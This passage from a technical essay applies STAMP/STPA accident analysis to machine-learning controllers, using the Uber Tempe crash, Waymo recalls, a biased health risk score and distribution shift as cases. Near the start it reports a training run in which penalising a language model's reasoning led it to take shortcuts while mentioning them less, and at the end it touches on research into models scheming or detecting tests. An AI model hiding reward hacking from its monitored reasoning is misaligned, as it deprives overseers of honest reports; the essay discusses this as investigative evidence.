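The text can still be evidence about the state estimate. In 425 cases across three of the models, Manalu and colleagues erased an object that the model had mentioned, and the new text never referred to the object as still present. So if the text mentions a pedestrian, some part of the network probably represented one. That supports the decoding claim, much as a successful probe would. If the text doesn't mention a pedestrian, the investigator can conclude much less, because a short explanation leaves out most of the scene.

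Training can also make the text less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a language model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which says that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% while words about them in its reasoning fell by 61%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

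This was a small run with a language model, not a driving policy, but developers could make the same training mistake with a car. If they penalised text that mentioned hazards the car failed to avoid, the policy might learn to leave the hazards out of the text instead of avoiding them. An investigator should therefore ask whether training ever scored the text, and how. The question may become more important if, as Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, more capable language models are harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

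## When a misclassification is a process-model flaw

Detectors misclassify many objects during ordinary driving. If a detector labels ten objects in each image, processes ten images a second and gets 90% of the labels right, it makes ten mistakes a second, or 36,000 an hour, and the car may still arrive safely. An investigator will therefore find wrong labels in a crash log whether or not any of them contributed to the crash.

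A wrong label is a process-model flaw only if it meets three conditions:

1. The error reaches a value on which the controller's command depends.
2. That value differs from reality at the time when it matters.
3. The difference helps to explain the unsafe control action.

### What the conditions exclude

The first condition excludes errors that don't affect the command. If a detector labels a van as a lorry and the planner treats the two alike, the command doesn't depend on the mistake. A tracker can also outweigh a wrong label with earlier ones. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016), which derives software tests from STPA, similarly limits process-model variables to the safety-critical ones that affect whether a command is safe to issue. The planner may read a probability, a speed or a predicted path, so the investigator has to trace the error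 from the label to that value.

The second condition excludes errors that occur too late or too early to matter. As in the braking example, an error that begins when it is already too late to stop can't explain a crash. An error can also end too early to explain one. If a car needs 29 metres to stop and the detector labels a pedestrian "other" only until the car is 60 metres away, the planner still has 31 metres in which to start braking. The relevant period runs from when a correct value would first have called for a different command to the last moment when that command could have prevented the loss.

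This condition also excludes accidents in which the value was right. In April 2026 a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Since the car detected the water, the investigator should look at the rule that made it slow down in response, and at whether the software assumed that slowing down was enough.

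The third condition excludes false values that made no difference in the accident. Suppose a planner leaves cyclists more room than pedestrians, so its commands depend on the label. The detector labels a pedestrian "cyclist", and the car brakes too late because the planner brakes too late for both. Correcting the label would not have made the command safe, so the fault is in the braking rule. The wrong label also made no difference if the planner commanded braking in time and the brakes didn't respond. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) follows the STPA handbook in separating such cases from unsafe commands.

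An investigator can test this condition by correcting the value and rerunning the software, as with the braking network. This test can miss a flaw when two errors are each enough to cause the unsafe command. If an object's label and position are both wrong, correcting only one may not change the command. The investigator should then correct both together and report them as a joint explanation.

### Is every wrong output a wrong model?

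Someone could object that these conditions are too strict. On this view, a perception network's job is to describe the world, so any false label makes its model wrong, whatever happens next.

But the process model that matters is the one used to choose the command, and a label is only evidence that goes into it. As the tracker example showed, the latest label can be wrong while the estimate is right, or the reverse, so a wrong label is neither necessary nor sufficient for a wrong process model. The objection is even weaker for a policy network, whose output is a command rather than a description.

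Harmless errors do deserve attention, as the objection says, because a wrong label that made no difference in one case may cause a crash in another. Investigators can record such an error as a mismatch and reserve "flaw" for errors that meet all three conditions. An analyst using STPA has no accident to explain, so for the third condition the analyst asks whether the error could lead to an unsafe control action.

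Meeting the conditions doesn't explain why the network produced the label. Qi and colleagues point out that the root cause may lie in the network's architecture, its training or the collection of its data, and that nobody can fully identify it by watching failures in operation. The report needs a separate finding on the root cause.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), records how the software labelled the woman and where it predicted she would go.

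The software gave each object a label and then usually a goal that suited the label. For example, the goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was generally to travel along that lane. The software combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path. Objects labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated them as static. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk got no goal either, although the software might predict a crossing from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

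| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's path |
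| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path |

The car's command depended on the path the software predicted for her, and the label mattered because it helped to determine that path. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. Its label was "bicycle" both 2.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact, but the predicted paths differed. At 2.5 seconds, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, and the car didn't react to her. At 1.2 seconds, it placed her in the car's path and registered an emergency. A predicted path comes from applying the assumed dynamics to the state estimate, so an error in either can make it wrong.

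The second condition holds because the predicted path was still wrong 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car could still have stopped within its braking limits. Uber limited the software's braking to 7 m/s² and let the braking increase by at most 5 m/s² per second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum. Starting at about 20 m/s, the car would have covered about 26 metres and slowed to 15 m/s in that time, then needed another 16 metres to stop. Travelling at 20 m/s without braking, it covered those 42 metres in a little over two seconds.

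Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, which would probably have shown that she was crossing. If she walked at 1.4 m/s, a typical pace, she moved about 3.6 metres, roughly the width of a lane, between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact.

The evidence for the third condition comes from a simulation Uber ran with its September 2018 software. The new version labelled her a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, which prevented the crash in the simulation. This is good evidence that errors in the process model helped cause the original crash. But the new software corrected both the label and the predicted path, so we can't tell from the simulation which correction was necessary.

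An investigator with the original software could make the corrections one at a time. Judging by the NTSB's description, a steady "pedestrian" label might have been enough, because the software could then have predicted a crossing from her speed. Keeping her earlier positions might not have been enough, because the software would still have treated her as static whenever the label was "other", and might still have predicted that a bicycle would follow its lane.

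The items in the record sort like this:

| Item | Where it belongs |
| --- | --- |
| First detection 5.6 seconds before impact | Not a flaw |
| Labels "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | State estimate |
| Earlier positions discarded at each change of label | Updating rule, which left the state estimate without a velocity |
| "Other" objects treated as static | Assumed dynamics |
| No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | Assumed dynamics |
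| One-second wait before emergency action | Control algorithm |
| No hard braking if it couldn't prevent the collision | Control algorithm |

The first row rules out late detection as the problem, because the car was more than 100 metres away when its radar detected her.

Analysts could reasonably disagree about several of the others. Leveson and Thomas put updating inside the control algorithm, so someone following them would record the discarded positions there and the missing velocity in the process model. The label "bicycle" is also partly right, since she was pushing one. The software's error came from the expectation that a bicycle follows its lane, which belongs to the assumed dynamics.

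The software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and this omission is harder to classify. The NTSB says this is why the software neither predicted her path correctly nor labelled her a pedestrian. In describing the software, the NTSB mentions crosswalks only in connection with goals, which suggests that the assumed dynamics were wrong. If her location also affected the label, the same design decision made the state estimate wrong too.

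The one-second wait began 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added it because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. The wait is part of the control algorithm, because the software contained only a fixed delay and no estimate of how likely a false alarm was. The STPA handbook allows a process model to include assumptions about sensors, but only the developers held the assumption behind this delay.

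By then the predicted path was right, so a wrong prediction can't explain what the car did next. The wait alone doesn't explain much either, because braking at once, within the software's own limits, would have reduced the impact speed only from about 17 m/s to 14 or 15. A different braking system could probably have done better. Volvo, which built the car, simulated its own emergency braking system, which was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. In the simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the system activated 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. The accident report should therefore list a process-model flaw in the earlier seconds and a control-algorithm flaw at the end.

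Uber's design also relied on the operator to intervene, but the software gave no alert when the wait began. The operator had been looking down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. In a CAST analysis, the developers' expectation that an operator would be watching could be a flaw in their own process model.

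### A pickup under tow

A process model can be wrong without any misclassification. In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup straddled a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup from behind, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit it too.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to the persistent mismatch between the orientations of the two trucks, which led the software to predict the pickup's motion incorrectly. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), gives the same account. It doesn't mention a wrong label, and the software must have detected the pickup in order to predict its motion.

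For example, suppose the software uses a simple motion model in which vehicles move in the direction they point. The tow truck pulls the pickup straight along the road at 10 m/s, but the pickup's body is 15 degrees out of line. The model then predicts that the pickup will move sideways at 10 × sin 15° = 2.6 m/s. Its predicted position two seconds ahead is more than 5 metres to one side, so the lane appears clear when it isn't. A more accurate label, such as "pickup" instead of "vehicle", would not correct the prediction.

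By Waymo's account, the error belongs to the assumed dynamics and meets the first two conditions. An analyst could instead place it in the state estimate, because the software may have had no value for whether a vehicle was under tow. The evidence for the third condition is weaker. Two cars made the same mistake with the same pickup, which makes a chance fault unlikely, but neither document reports a rerun with the prediction corrected, and the filing lists the cause as "NR" (not reported).

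### An accurate score for the wrong thing

The second condition requires a comparison with reality, and sometimes it isn't obvious which part of reality to use. *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems* (Walsh and Schulker, 2025) analyses a health system that used a machine-learning model to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The developers trained the model on past insurance claims to predict future costs, which they used as a proxy for medical need. The system automatically enrolled patients who scored above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th for evaluation.

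A later analysis found that Black patients in the programme were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score. Walsh and Schulker explain that some groups use essential medical services less, so their claims understate their needs.

Suppose two patients each have five chronic conditions and need the programme equally. One will claim $12,000 next year, and the other, who sees doctors less often, will claim $7,000. Even if a model trained to predict claims gets both figures exactly right, a cut-off equivalent to $10,000 will admit only the first patient.

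The score of $7,000 is accurate as a forecast of claims but not as a measure of need. The investigator should compare a value with the variable that the control algorithm uses it to represent, which may differ from the target in the training data. Here that variable is need, because the health system used the score to decide who needed care, and the safety constraint in the CAST analysis is that the system must enrol high-risk patients. The score was therefore wrong. The other two conditions also hold, since enrolment depended on the score and a score based on need would have given both patients the same result.

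An analyst could argue that the score was correct and the flaw was in the control algorithm, because the enrolment rule should never have used predicted claims. The score's name helps to settle this. If the system calls it "risk", the state estimate is false, but if the system calls it "expected claims", the rule is at fault. Walsh and Schulker call it a "risk" score, which favours treating the state estimate as false. They recommend training the model to predict something else, such as the number of active chronic conditions. That would fix the flaw under either description, but training the model to predict claims more accurately would not.

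The engineers who chose claims as a proxy and the administrators who approved the model also lacked feedback about how it performed in use. Letting doctors make the decision wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because Walsh and Schulker note that doctors may have the same bias.

### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

Since 2025, Waymo cars have repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) describes cars that had stopped for a bus, or were stopping, and then set off again too early. This suggests that the problem was not a failure to recognise the buses or their signals.

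According to the filing, a software release in August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do. After the release, a car waiting for a bus could determine that it might be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and would move to get out of the way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and reported no collisions.

This account separates recognition from decision clearly enough to classify what went wrong. The cars were yielding to the bus, so a failure to recognise it doesn't explain why they moved. The false value in the process model was that the car was impeding another vehicle. That value came from a prediction of the other vehicle's behaviour. The prediction belongs to the model's assumed dynamics, although an analyst could count the vehicle's intention as part of its current state. The rule that prioritised getting out of the way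 over waiting belongs to the control algorithm, and Waymo's update changed it. Correcting only the prediction would have left the rule in place, and another false prediction could have triggered it.

The NTSB's 2026 record supports a much narrower finding. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from March, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January, about two months after the update. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

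The assistant's answer was incorrect feedback and probably helps explain the command. But the NTSB doesn't report how the car's own software had classified the signals. The answer may have overridden a correct classification, or the software may have had no firm classification to override. An investigator can record the false answer but should mark the car's own classification as "not established".

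The preliminary report gives no probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added an incident from 25 March to its investigation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry on 9 November because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said its update was complete. The inquiry will examine what caused the later incidents, and until it does, the recall filing's explanation applies only to those before the update.

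## When distribution shift is a process-model flaw

An investigator who finds a false value in a process model still has to explain how it got there. For a neural network, a common explanation is distribution shift, a difference between the data the network was trained on and the data it receives in use. A company might report, for example, that its car missed a pedestrian because the training images included few night scenes. This explanation can be true without identifying a flaw in any controller.

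### Three kinds of shift

Let x be an input, such as an image, and y the correct answer for it, such as "person" or "no person". Then p(x) is how common each input is, and p(y) is how common each answer is. The expression p(y | x) means the probability of each answer for a given input, and p(x | y) means the probability of each input for a given answer. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, define three kinds of shift:

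- **Covariate shift:** p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, a camera network trained on daytime images runs at night.
- **Label shift:** p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not. For example, a hospital starts using a network that another hospital trained. The disease is more common among its patients, but it looks the same on a scan.
- **Concept shift:** p(y | x) changes but p(x) does not. For example, a network predicts from temperature and pressure whether a reactor is safe to heat. The plant changes its catalyst, and readings that used to be safe now come before a runaway reaction.

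Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with a class that was missing from the training data. Here the term is used as in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026), where the classes stay the same and only their frequencies change. Real shifts are often mixtures. At night, for example, images are darker and there are fewer pedestrians.

A policy network outputs commands, so its inputs may have no correct label. For these networks, Hodge and colleagues separate shifts that change only the observations, such as nightfall, from shifts that change the dynamics of the environment, such as a loss of tyre grip. This distinction suits STAMP well because the first kind of shift can make the process model's state estimate wrong and the second can make its assumed dynamics wrong.

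### A fact about two sets of data

Distribution shift is a difference between training data and data from use, neither of which is part of the controller. If a company moves a self-driving car from Arizona to Norway, its cameras start to record snow. The data has shifted, but the network's weights have not changed, and the car may still drive well.

Whether there is a shift also depends on which data the investigator compares. Suppose people appear in 1% of the training images, 1% of the images from the whole fleet, and 10% of the images from outside one railway station. Compared with the training images, the fleet's images show no label shift, but the station's images do. An accident report that blames "distribution shift" should therefore specify the two sets of data being compared. A single crash image can't establish whether there was a shift, because an unusual image can turn up without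 one.

Shift doesn't always cause failure, as Lin and Lee (2025) point out in *Monitor and Recover*. Networks also fail without it. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a detector for European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the designers intended, while a rare European sign is within them but may have too few examples in the training data. The way the developers set up the training may also prevent the network from learning a sign that the data does cover. In that case, looking for a shift would not lead an investigator to the cause.

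To classify a shift as a process-model flaw, the investigator has to name a controller and identify something in its process model that the change made false. The earlier conditions for a flaw then apply. For example, "the car moved to Norway" describes only a shift, so the investigator would need to add a flaw such as "the braking software used a friction coefficient of 0.7 on ice."

### Two precedents without machine learning

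Engineers had this problem long before they used neural networks. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path about 40 seconds into flight, broke up and exploded. Its inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's motion, reused Ariane 4 software. The Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster early in its flight, so a value that depended on this speed grew far larger than it had on the Ariane 4.

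BTW Media reports that the software tried to store this value as a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The conversion caused an error, and both identical units shut down. The software that controlled the rocket's attitude then processed an error message as flight data.

Leveson's 2011 book lists the Ariane 5 accident under two kinds of flaw. It puts the outdated assumption in the inertial software under unsafe control algorithms, and the false attitude in the control software under incorrect process models. Both entries are reasonable because they concern different parts of the system. A third finding concerns the engineers, since BTW Media reports that the specification for the inertial system left out the Ariane 5's trajectory. One shift therefore leads to three findings, and only the false attitude is clearly an error in a state estimate.

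Leveson's other example is the pacemaker. Its designers assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly in the doctor's office while the doctor programmed it. Doctors later began to use pacemakers in children, so the assumptions behind the hazard analysis and the controls no longer held. An investigator can record that these assumptions failed without finding any value for "adult" or "lying still" inside the device. Leveson concludes that engineers should record their assumptions where others can find them and recheck them when the use changes.

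### Five places to record a shift

STAMP offers at least five places for a shift in an accident report, and each suits some shifts better than others.

Leveson's diagram of control flaws includes an unidentified or out-of-range disturbance to the process. The wind that pushed the drone off course fits this description, but darkness doesn't, because it changes what the camera records without moving the car or the pedestrian. Even for wind, the investigator still has to find out who was responsible for the limit, because a speed is out of range only relative to a limit that someone chose or forgot to choose.

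The diagram also includes changes to the process over time. Brakes that wear out after training fit this entry well, but the pacemaker fits badly because the shift from adults to children was a difference between patients, not a change in any one patient. The entry is most useful for finding out who knew about a change and whether they told the people who needed to know. For example, one factor in the loss of contact with the SOHO spacecraft in 1998 was that nobody told the operators about a change to a procedure for slowing down its gyroscopes.

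The investigator should record the flaw under the network's assumed dynamics if the weights suit a process that behaves differently from the real one. The drone in wind and the car on a wet road may both qualify. The test described earlier, which returns only the changed property to its training value, should be used to support this classification. If a network fails to detect people in the dark, the flaw is in its state estimate. The network has derived the wrong state from its feedback, since darkness doesn't affect how people move or how the car brakes.

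A shift can also make a control algorithm inadequate while the process model stays correct. For example, a warehouse robot might be programmed to stop whenever people are nearby and wait for them to leave. If the company opens the warehouse to the public, the robot could stop in front of a fire exit and stay there because the crowd never clears. It would have detected everyone and predicted their movements correctly, but its waiting rule suited an almost empty building.

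The last place the flaw may be is the engineers' model of where the network would work. Leveson notes that software may control physical systems that differ from what its programmers assumed and tested. If the engineers knew that the network missed people at night and released it anyway, their model was right about this and the flaw was in their decision. As with the drone's developers, an entry for the engineers can't replace one for the network.

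So the report will often need two entries, one for the people who decided to use the network in these conditions and one for the value or rule in the car that those conditions made wrong.

### When the odds change

Label shift is the hardest of the three to spot, because every image can look ordinary. Suppose a network estimates the probability that a person is in the car's path. In its training data, the odds that someone was in the path were 1 to 99. Outside the railway station, they are 1 to 9. The network receives an image with features that are 20 times as likely when a person is in the path as when nobody is.

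The correct calculation is:

new odds = strength of the evidence × starting odds

| Starting odds | Calculation | New odds | Probability of a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 99 (training) | 20 × 1/99 | 0.20 to 1 | 17% |
| 1 to 9 (station) | 20 × 1/9 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |

If the network reports a person only when its output is above 50%, and that output still reflects the training odds, it reports nobody. It has still processed the evidence correctly, and the same image would have produced the same output during training. With the training odds, the network reports a person only if the evidence favours one by more than 99 to 1, although anything above 9 to 1 should be enough at the station.

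*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how to correct a probability like this without retraining the network: divide the output odds by the old starting odds and multiply by the new ones. Here the starting odds rose by a factor of 11, so the output odds should rise from 0.20 to 2.2. The paper also notes that developers often train medical models on a more balanced mix of cases than occurs in use, which produces the opposite error. If the training odds had been 1 to 1, the network would have given a probability of 95%, even on roads where the right answer was 17%.

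The starting odds are the probabilities the controller should use for the state of the road before it processes the image, so they belong with the state estimate. A tracker may store them as a number in its code, but a network usually doesn't store them separately, and the investigator shouldn't assume that they match the training data. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) uses the term "implicit prior" for the base rate that is consistent with a classifier's own outputs. Measuring it gives better evidence than the proportion of people in the training set, because many networks give overconfident probabilities.

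The investigator also has to establish the odds of a person appearing in an image during use, normally by having people label a sample of logged images. In 200 images from outside the station, the labelers should find about 20 with a person, compared with about two in 200 training images.

The threshold makes the fault harder to classify. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists two repairs for label shift, adjusting the output probabilities or moving the decision threshold. In this example, lowering the threshold from 50% to about 8% has the same effect as correcting the odds. As with the health system's risk score, where the fault lies depends partly on what the designers meant the output to represent. If they meant 17% to be the probability of a person, it is false, and the process model has a flaw. If they meant it only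 as a score, the fault more naturally lies in the threshold.

A threshold of 50% is also a poor choice for a car. If hitting a person is 99 times as bad as braking for nobody, the car should brake whenever the probability is above 1%. With that threshold, it would have braked at 17%, even using the old odds. Correcting either the odds or the threshold would have prevented the unsafe command, so the report should include both.

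A tracker can make the error much worse. Suppose it starts from even odds and multiplies together the network's output odds from three images, each of which provides independent evidence of 20 to 1 for a person. The tracker counts the training odds three times and calculates odds of about 121 to 1 against a person, when the correct odds at the station are about 889 to 1 in favour. The fix is to divide the training odds out of each output before combining the outputs.

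No correction of this kind helps with a class that was missing from the training data. If the network gives a class zero probability, multiplying by new odds still gives zero.

### What Leveson's definitions make of a shift

For some shifts, the 2011 and 2026 definitions by Leveson lead to different findings, because only the 2011 one covers more than the current state:

| What happened | 2011 definition | 2026 definition |
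| --- | --- | --- |
| The network misses a person in the dark | Process-model flaw | Process-model flaw |
| The network keeps the old odds and reports nobody, but a person is there | Process-model flaw | Process-model flaw |
| The brakes have worn, and the car brakes too late for an obstacle it has located correctly | Process-model flaw, in how the process changes | Fault in the algorithm |
| The robot waits in front of a fire exit | Process-model flaw, as a control law | Fault in the algorithm |

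The definition adopted earlier includes assumed dynamics but not control laws, so it gives the same answer as the 2011 book for the brakes and the 2026 article for the robot. For a policy network, the entry about the brakes would still need evidence that the weights suit new brakes better than worn ones.

Leveson's 2026 article still addresses shift, despite its narrower definition. She writes that accidents usually follow some kind of change, and that risk grows when changes violate the assumptions of the original design. She recommends identifying these assumptions during the hazard analysis and monitoring them. At Moerdijk, a routine check for changes in the catalyst could have warned the company before the explosion. For a network, the equivalent might be a monthly check of the share of images that contain people. If that share rose from 1% to 10%, someone would need to check the network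 again under either definition.

### Adding feedback about the shift

Engineers can also give the system feedback about shift while it is running. An out-of-distribution detector is designed to recognise inputs that don't come from the same distribution as the training data. When it flags one, the car can slow down, hand over to a person or switch to another controller.

Diemert and Weber's *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) shows how to represent this in STAMP. It separates the system that does the work from a managing system that monitors and reconfigures it, and treats the managing system's store of knowledge as a shared process model. In a car, that store might contain the value "conditions match training". This value has a clear meaning and the car can log it, so an investigator can easily check it.

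The value can also be false. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the common detectors measure something other than whether an input is out of distribution. Some measure how uncertain the network is about which label to choose. A network trained on cats and dogs can be very confident that an aeroplane is a dog, while an ordinary but blurry cat can set off a false alarm. Other detectors measure how far the network's activations are from those it produced in training. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and tested whether such a detector could pick out images of dogs. It scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because training had never required the network to distinguish cats from dogs.

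A detector that examines one image at a time can't recognise the label shift at the station, because each image of a person looks like the ones in the training data. It would also miss worn brakes. Hodge and colleagues suggest detecting changes in dynamics by comparing how the system behaves with how it behaved in training. For the brakes, that could mean checking whether the car slows down as much as it should after each braking command.

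Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, may be an example of a monitor that missed a change in conditions. NHTSA is investigating whether the system's software failed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. The agency lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek quotes the agency's finding that, in the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras. NHTSA (2026) was still gathering information when it wrote to Tesla in July. If the finding holds, the drivers lacked feedback that the cameras were impaired, and an investigator should ask whether the drivers assumed the system was working normally.

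*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin and Lee, 2025) favors monitoring safety directly, because unfamiliar inputs don't always lead to danger. The monitor predicts the car's path and calculates how close it will come to breaking a safety rule. It adjusts the range around each prediction as conditions change, which provides a statistical guarantee under any amount of shift. But this type of guarantee covers the error rate over a long run, so the monitor can still be wrong just before a crash.

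Lin and Lee also try to recover from a shift by editing the input, for example by removing noise or improving the contrast, until it looks more like the training data. This partly restored the accuracy of image classifiers. Editing can't recover a pedestrian whom glare has completely hidden, and it doesn't correct for changed odds or worn brakes. If a car uses this method, the investigator needs the edited image as well as the original, because the network received the edited one.

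The response to an alarm can be unsafe too. Diemert and Weber point out that some responses are safe only under certain conditions, and that the managing system must check those conditions before choosing such a response. Pulling over is safe only if the side of the road is clear, and the darkness that set off the alarm may also hide a cyclist there.

### Tracing a shift to its source

Suppose a car hits a pedestrian at night, and its logged images are much darker than those in the training data. The network may have been poorly trained for the dark, or a faulty exposure setting may have darkened the images even though the street was well lit. In the second case, extra training on night scenes would be the wrong repair.

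Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps*, suggest mapping how data moves from the environment through the system and asking three questions. Which subsystem did the shift come from? Which component in that subsystem could have caused it? If none did, can a change in the environment explain it? For the dark images, the investigator would check the camera's settings and software version, then compare the images with those from another camera and with the time of day and street lighting.

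Mistaking the source of a shift can also make the estimate of how much harm it did less accurate. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music subscription. Recorded listening can fall because customers listen less, or because a fault in the data pipeline replaces the counts with zeros. One standard method assumes that the customers have changed. Its estimate of the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) was off by 0.01 when that was true and by 0.16 when the pipeline was at fault, which was worse than assuming that nothing had changed.

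Their own method starts with older data whose correct answers are known. The engineers reproduce each change in this data, for instance by blanking out the same share of values or giving more weight to the kinds of customers who have become more common. They run the model, undo one change, and run it again. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of that change. In a 12-week demonstration, a failure that affected a large share of the records mattered little, while a seemingly smaller problem with payment data mattered more. The method also missed a sharp fall in accuracy in week 8. The faults were simulated, the data came in tables, and the engineers already knew which faults to reproduce, so a real crash would be harder to analyze.

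Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, did something similar with images. Their networks outlined multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans from 53 patients. When they tested a network against a different expert's outlines, they attributed 7.4 percentage points of lost accuracy to the change of expert and 1.6 to differences in the scans. When they tested on scans from a new centre, they attributed 6.5 points to the scans and 2.6 to the outlines. These figures are averages of results that varied a great deal between tests, and the method needs a correct diagram of what causes what. The effect of changing experts still matters to an investigator, because if the people labelling the crash images use different rules from those who labelled the training images, some of the network's apparent errors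 come from that difference in rules.

Average effects still don't explain a particular crash, but they can show how plausible an explanation is. In the tests by Watson and colleagues described earlier, TaxiNet got the aircraft's heading wrong in about 9% of bright images and 46% of dark ones. If the two sets were otherwise similar and darkness never prevented an error, about 81% of the errors in the dark would not have happened in bright light.

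For the crash itself, the investigator can rerun the network on brightened copies of the logged images, with irrelevant edits as a control. If only the brightening makes the network detect the pedestrian in time to stop, that is good evidence that darkness caused the error. The evidence is weaker if brightening also adds details that the camera never recorded. Images from a second camera with better exposure would be a fairer test.

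This still doesn't show whether the images were dark because of the street or because of a faulty camera setting. Leest and colleagues include "cannot determine" among the possible results of their 2025 method, and accident investigators need the same option. If the camera's settings weren't logged and no other camera recorded the street, the investigator can report that the images were too dark for the network and that the reason is undetermined.

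## Writing about a network's beliefs

In the STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas write that the Mars Polar Lander's software "thought the spacecraft had landed". On the next page they use the same verb for the pilots of a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the thrust reversers, which help slow the aircraft, did not deploy. The pilots thought the reversers would deploy as usual and increased engine power, which pushed the aircraft forward until it hit an embankment.

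The pilots' expectation came from earlier landings, so an investigator can ask what they had experienced and what the cockpit showed them. The lander's software held a value that meant "landed", and an investigator can trace what set it. A policy network may hold no such value, in which case "the network thought the road was clear" doesn't refer to anything that anyone has found.

### One vocabulary for every controller

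In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) writes that "all controllers form beliefs". In his diagram, managers, human operators and automated controllers all have the same box, labelled "process model (beliefs)".

Using the term "process model" for both people and software is practical because many accidents involve the two having conflicting information about the same process. In the Moscow accident, the pilots expected reverse thrust, but the reverser system had no signal that the aircraft was on the ground. An investigator who records both as process models can compare them directly and look for the feedback that would have corrected each one. An investigator who uses separate terms could easily describe the same accident as "pilot error" in one chapter and "switch failure" in another.

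But the comparison needs only a shared category, and "process model" already provides one. The word "belief" also suggests that the network understands what it believes, has reasons for it, and can be held responsible for acting on it. These things are usually true of people who believe something, but a log of a network's outputs doesn't show any of them.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises similar language in research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers. Some researchers reported that language models often "know" when someone is testing them, because the models could tell transcripts of tests from other transcripts. The paper compares this to claiming that an image classifier knows whether the computer it runs on is indoors because it can sort indoor scenes from outdoor ones. It recommends not attributing a complex mental process when a simpler explanation is available,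 but accepts that a researcher could reasonably define mental states by what those states do.

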